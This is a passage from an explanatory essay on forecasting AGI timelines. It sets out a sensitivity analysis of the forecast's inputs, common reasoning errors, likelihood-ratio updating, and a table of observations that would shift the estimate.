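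The forecast for AGI within five years depends most on the chance that someone can build it in that time if known ideas suffice. Raising that chance from 30% to 90% raises the forecast from 20% to 50%. Raising the chance that known ideas suffice from 30% to 70% raises the forecast from 26% to 45%. The missing idea's chance of arrival matters less. It ranges from about 24% for a deep-learning-sized idea at the present pace to about 52% for a transformer-sized one at the faster pace, and that whole increase raises the forecast only from 34% to 38%. Alexander's rule matters most to people who are fairly sure that something is missing. Someone who put the chance that known ideas suffice at 10% would get more than half of their 0.42 from the rule.

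### Common errors

Some mistakes can shift these inputs a long way:

- Counting copies as independent evidence. If each of ten developers' choices favored step 4 by 1.5 to 1, together they would raise a probability of 50% to 98%. If seven of the ten copied the other three, it should rise only to 77%.
- Treating "no rival has won" as "no rival exists." One trader on Manifold stopped betting against the transformer because they expected researchers mostly to give up looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning. In that case the transformer would stay ahead even if a better design were possible.
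- Moving between levels of description. Alexander argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks because the brain is one. Readers objected that the brain doesn't seem to learn by backpropagation, and he replied that both are networks whose connections change with data, much as coal and nuclear plants are both power plants. That supports a claim about the paradigm, but not the claim that researchers know the right architecture or training recipe.
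- Choosing the starting event after seeing the answer. Anyone who uses the waiting-time rule should decide how large the missing idea is before working out the dates.

### What should change the estimate

An observation is strong evidence for a claim if it is much more likely when the claim is true than when the claim is false. The odds on the claim after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of those two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio.

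By this standard, the transformer's continued lead is very weak evidence for the claim. Metaculus forecasters are nearly certain that transformers will still lead most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Suppose the chance is 99% if no major idea is missing and 95% if one is, since a missing idea is unlikely to emerge and overtake transformers by then. The likelihood ratio is 1.04, so seeing transformers still in the lead would raise a 50% probability that no major idea is missing to 51%.

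These observations would tell us more:

| Observation | What it should change |
| --- | --- |
| A system built from published parts learns an unfamiliar job over several months and keeps its older skills | Raises the chance that known ideas suffice |
| Several well-funded attempts at this fail at full scale, and nobody can explain why | Lowers it |
| A developer correctly predicts, before training a model, how well it will learn new work | Raises the chance that someone can build AGI from known ideas |
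| A design from outside the mainstream improves faster with scale than transformers do | Raises the chance that a missing idea arrives soon, and lowers confidence that the list of options was complete |
| Rivals match an important unpublished method within months | Raises the chance of reproduction |
| One developer keeps a large lead for two years while rivals with similar computing power try to catch up | Lowers it |

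Some observations are evidence about how fast the search is moving but not about whether an idea is missing. One participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* came to expect AGI sooner after OpenAI released o1, because the release suggested that the leading laboratories can change their methods when the old ones bring diminishing returns.

A forecaster might put the chance of seeing the system that learns a job by the end of 2027 at 30% if known ideas suffice for AGI and 5% if they don't. The second figure isn't zero because AGI could still require some other new idea after such a system appears. The ratio of the two is 6, so seeing the system would raise a 50% probability that known ideas suffice to 86%. If 2027 ends without one, the ratio is 70/95, or 0.74, and the 50% falls to 42%.
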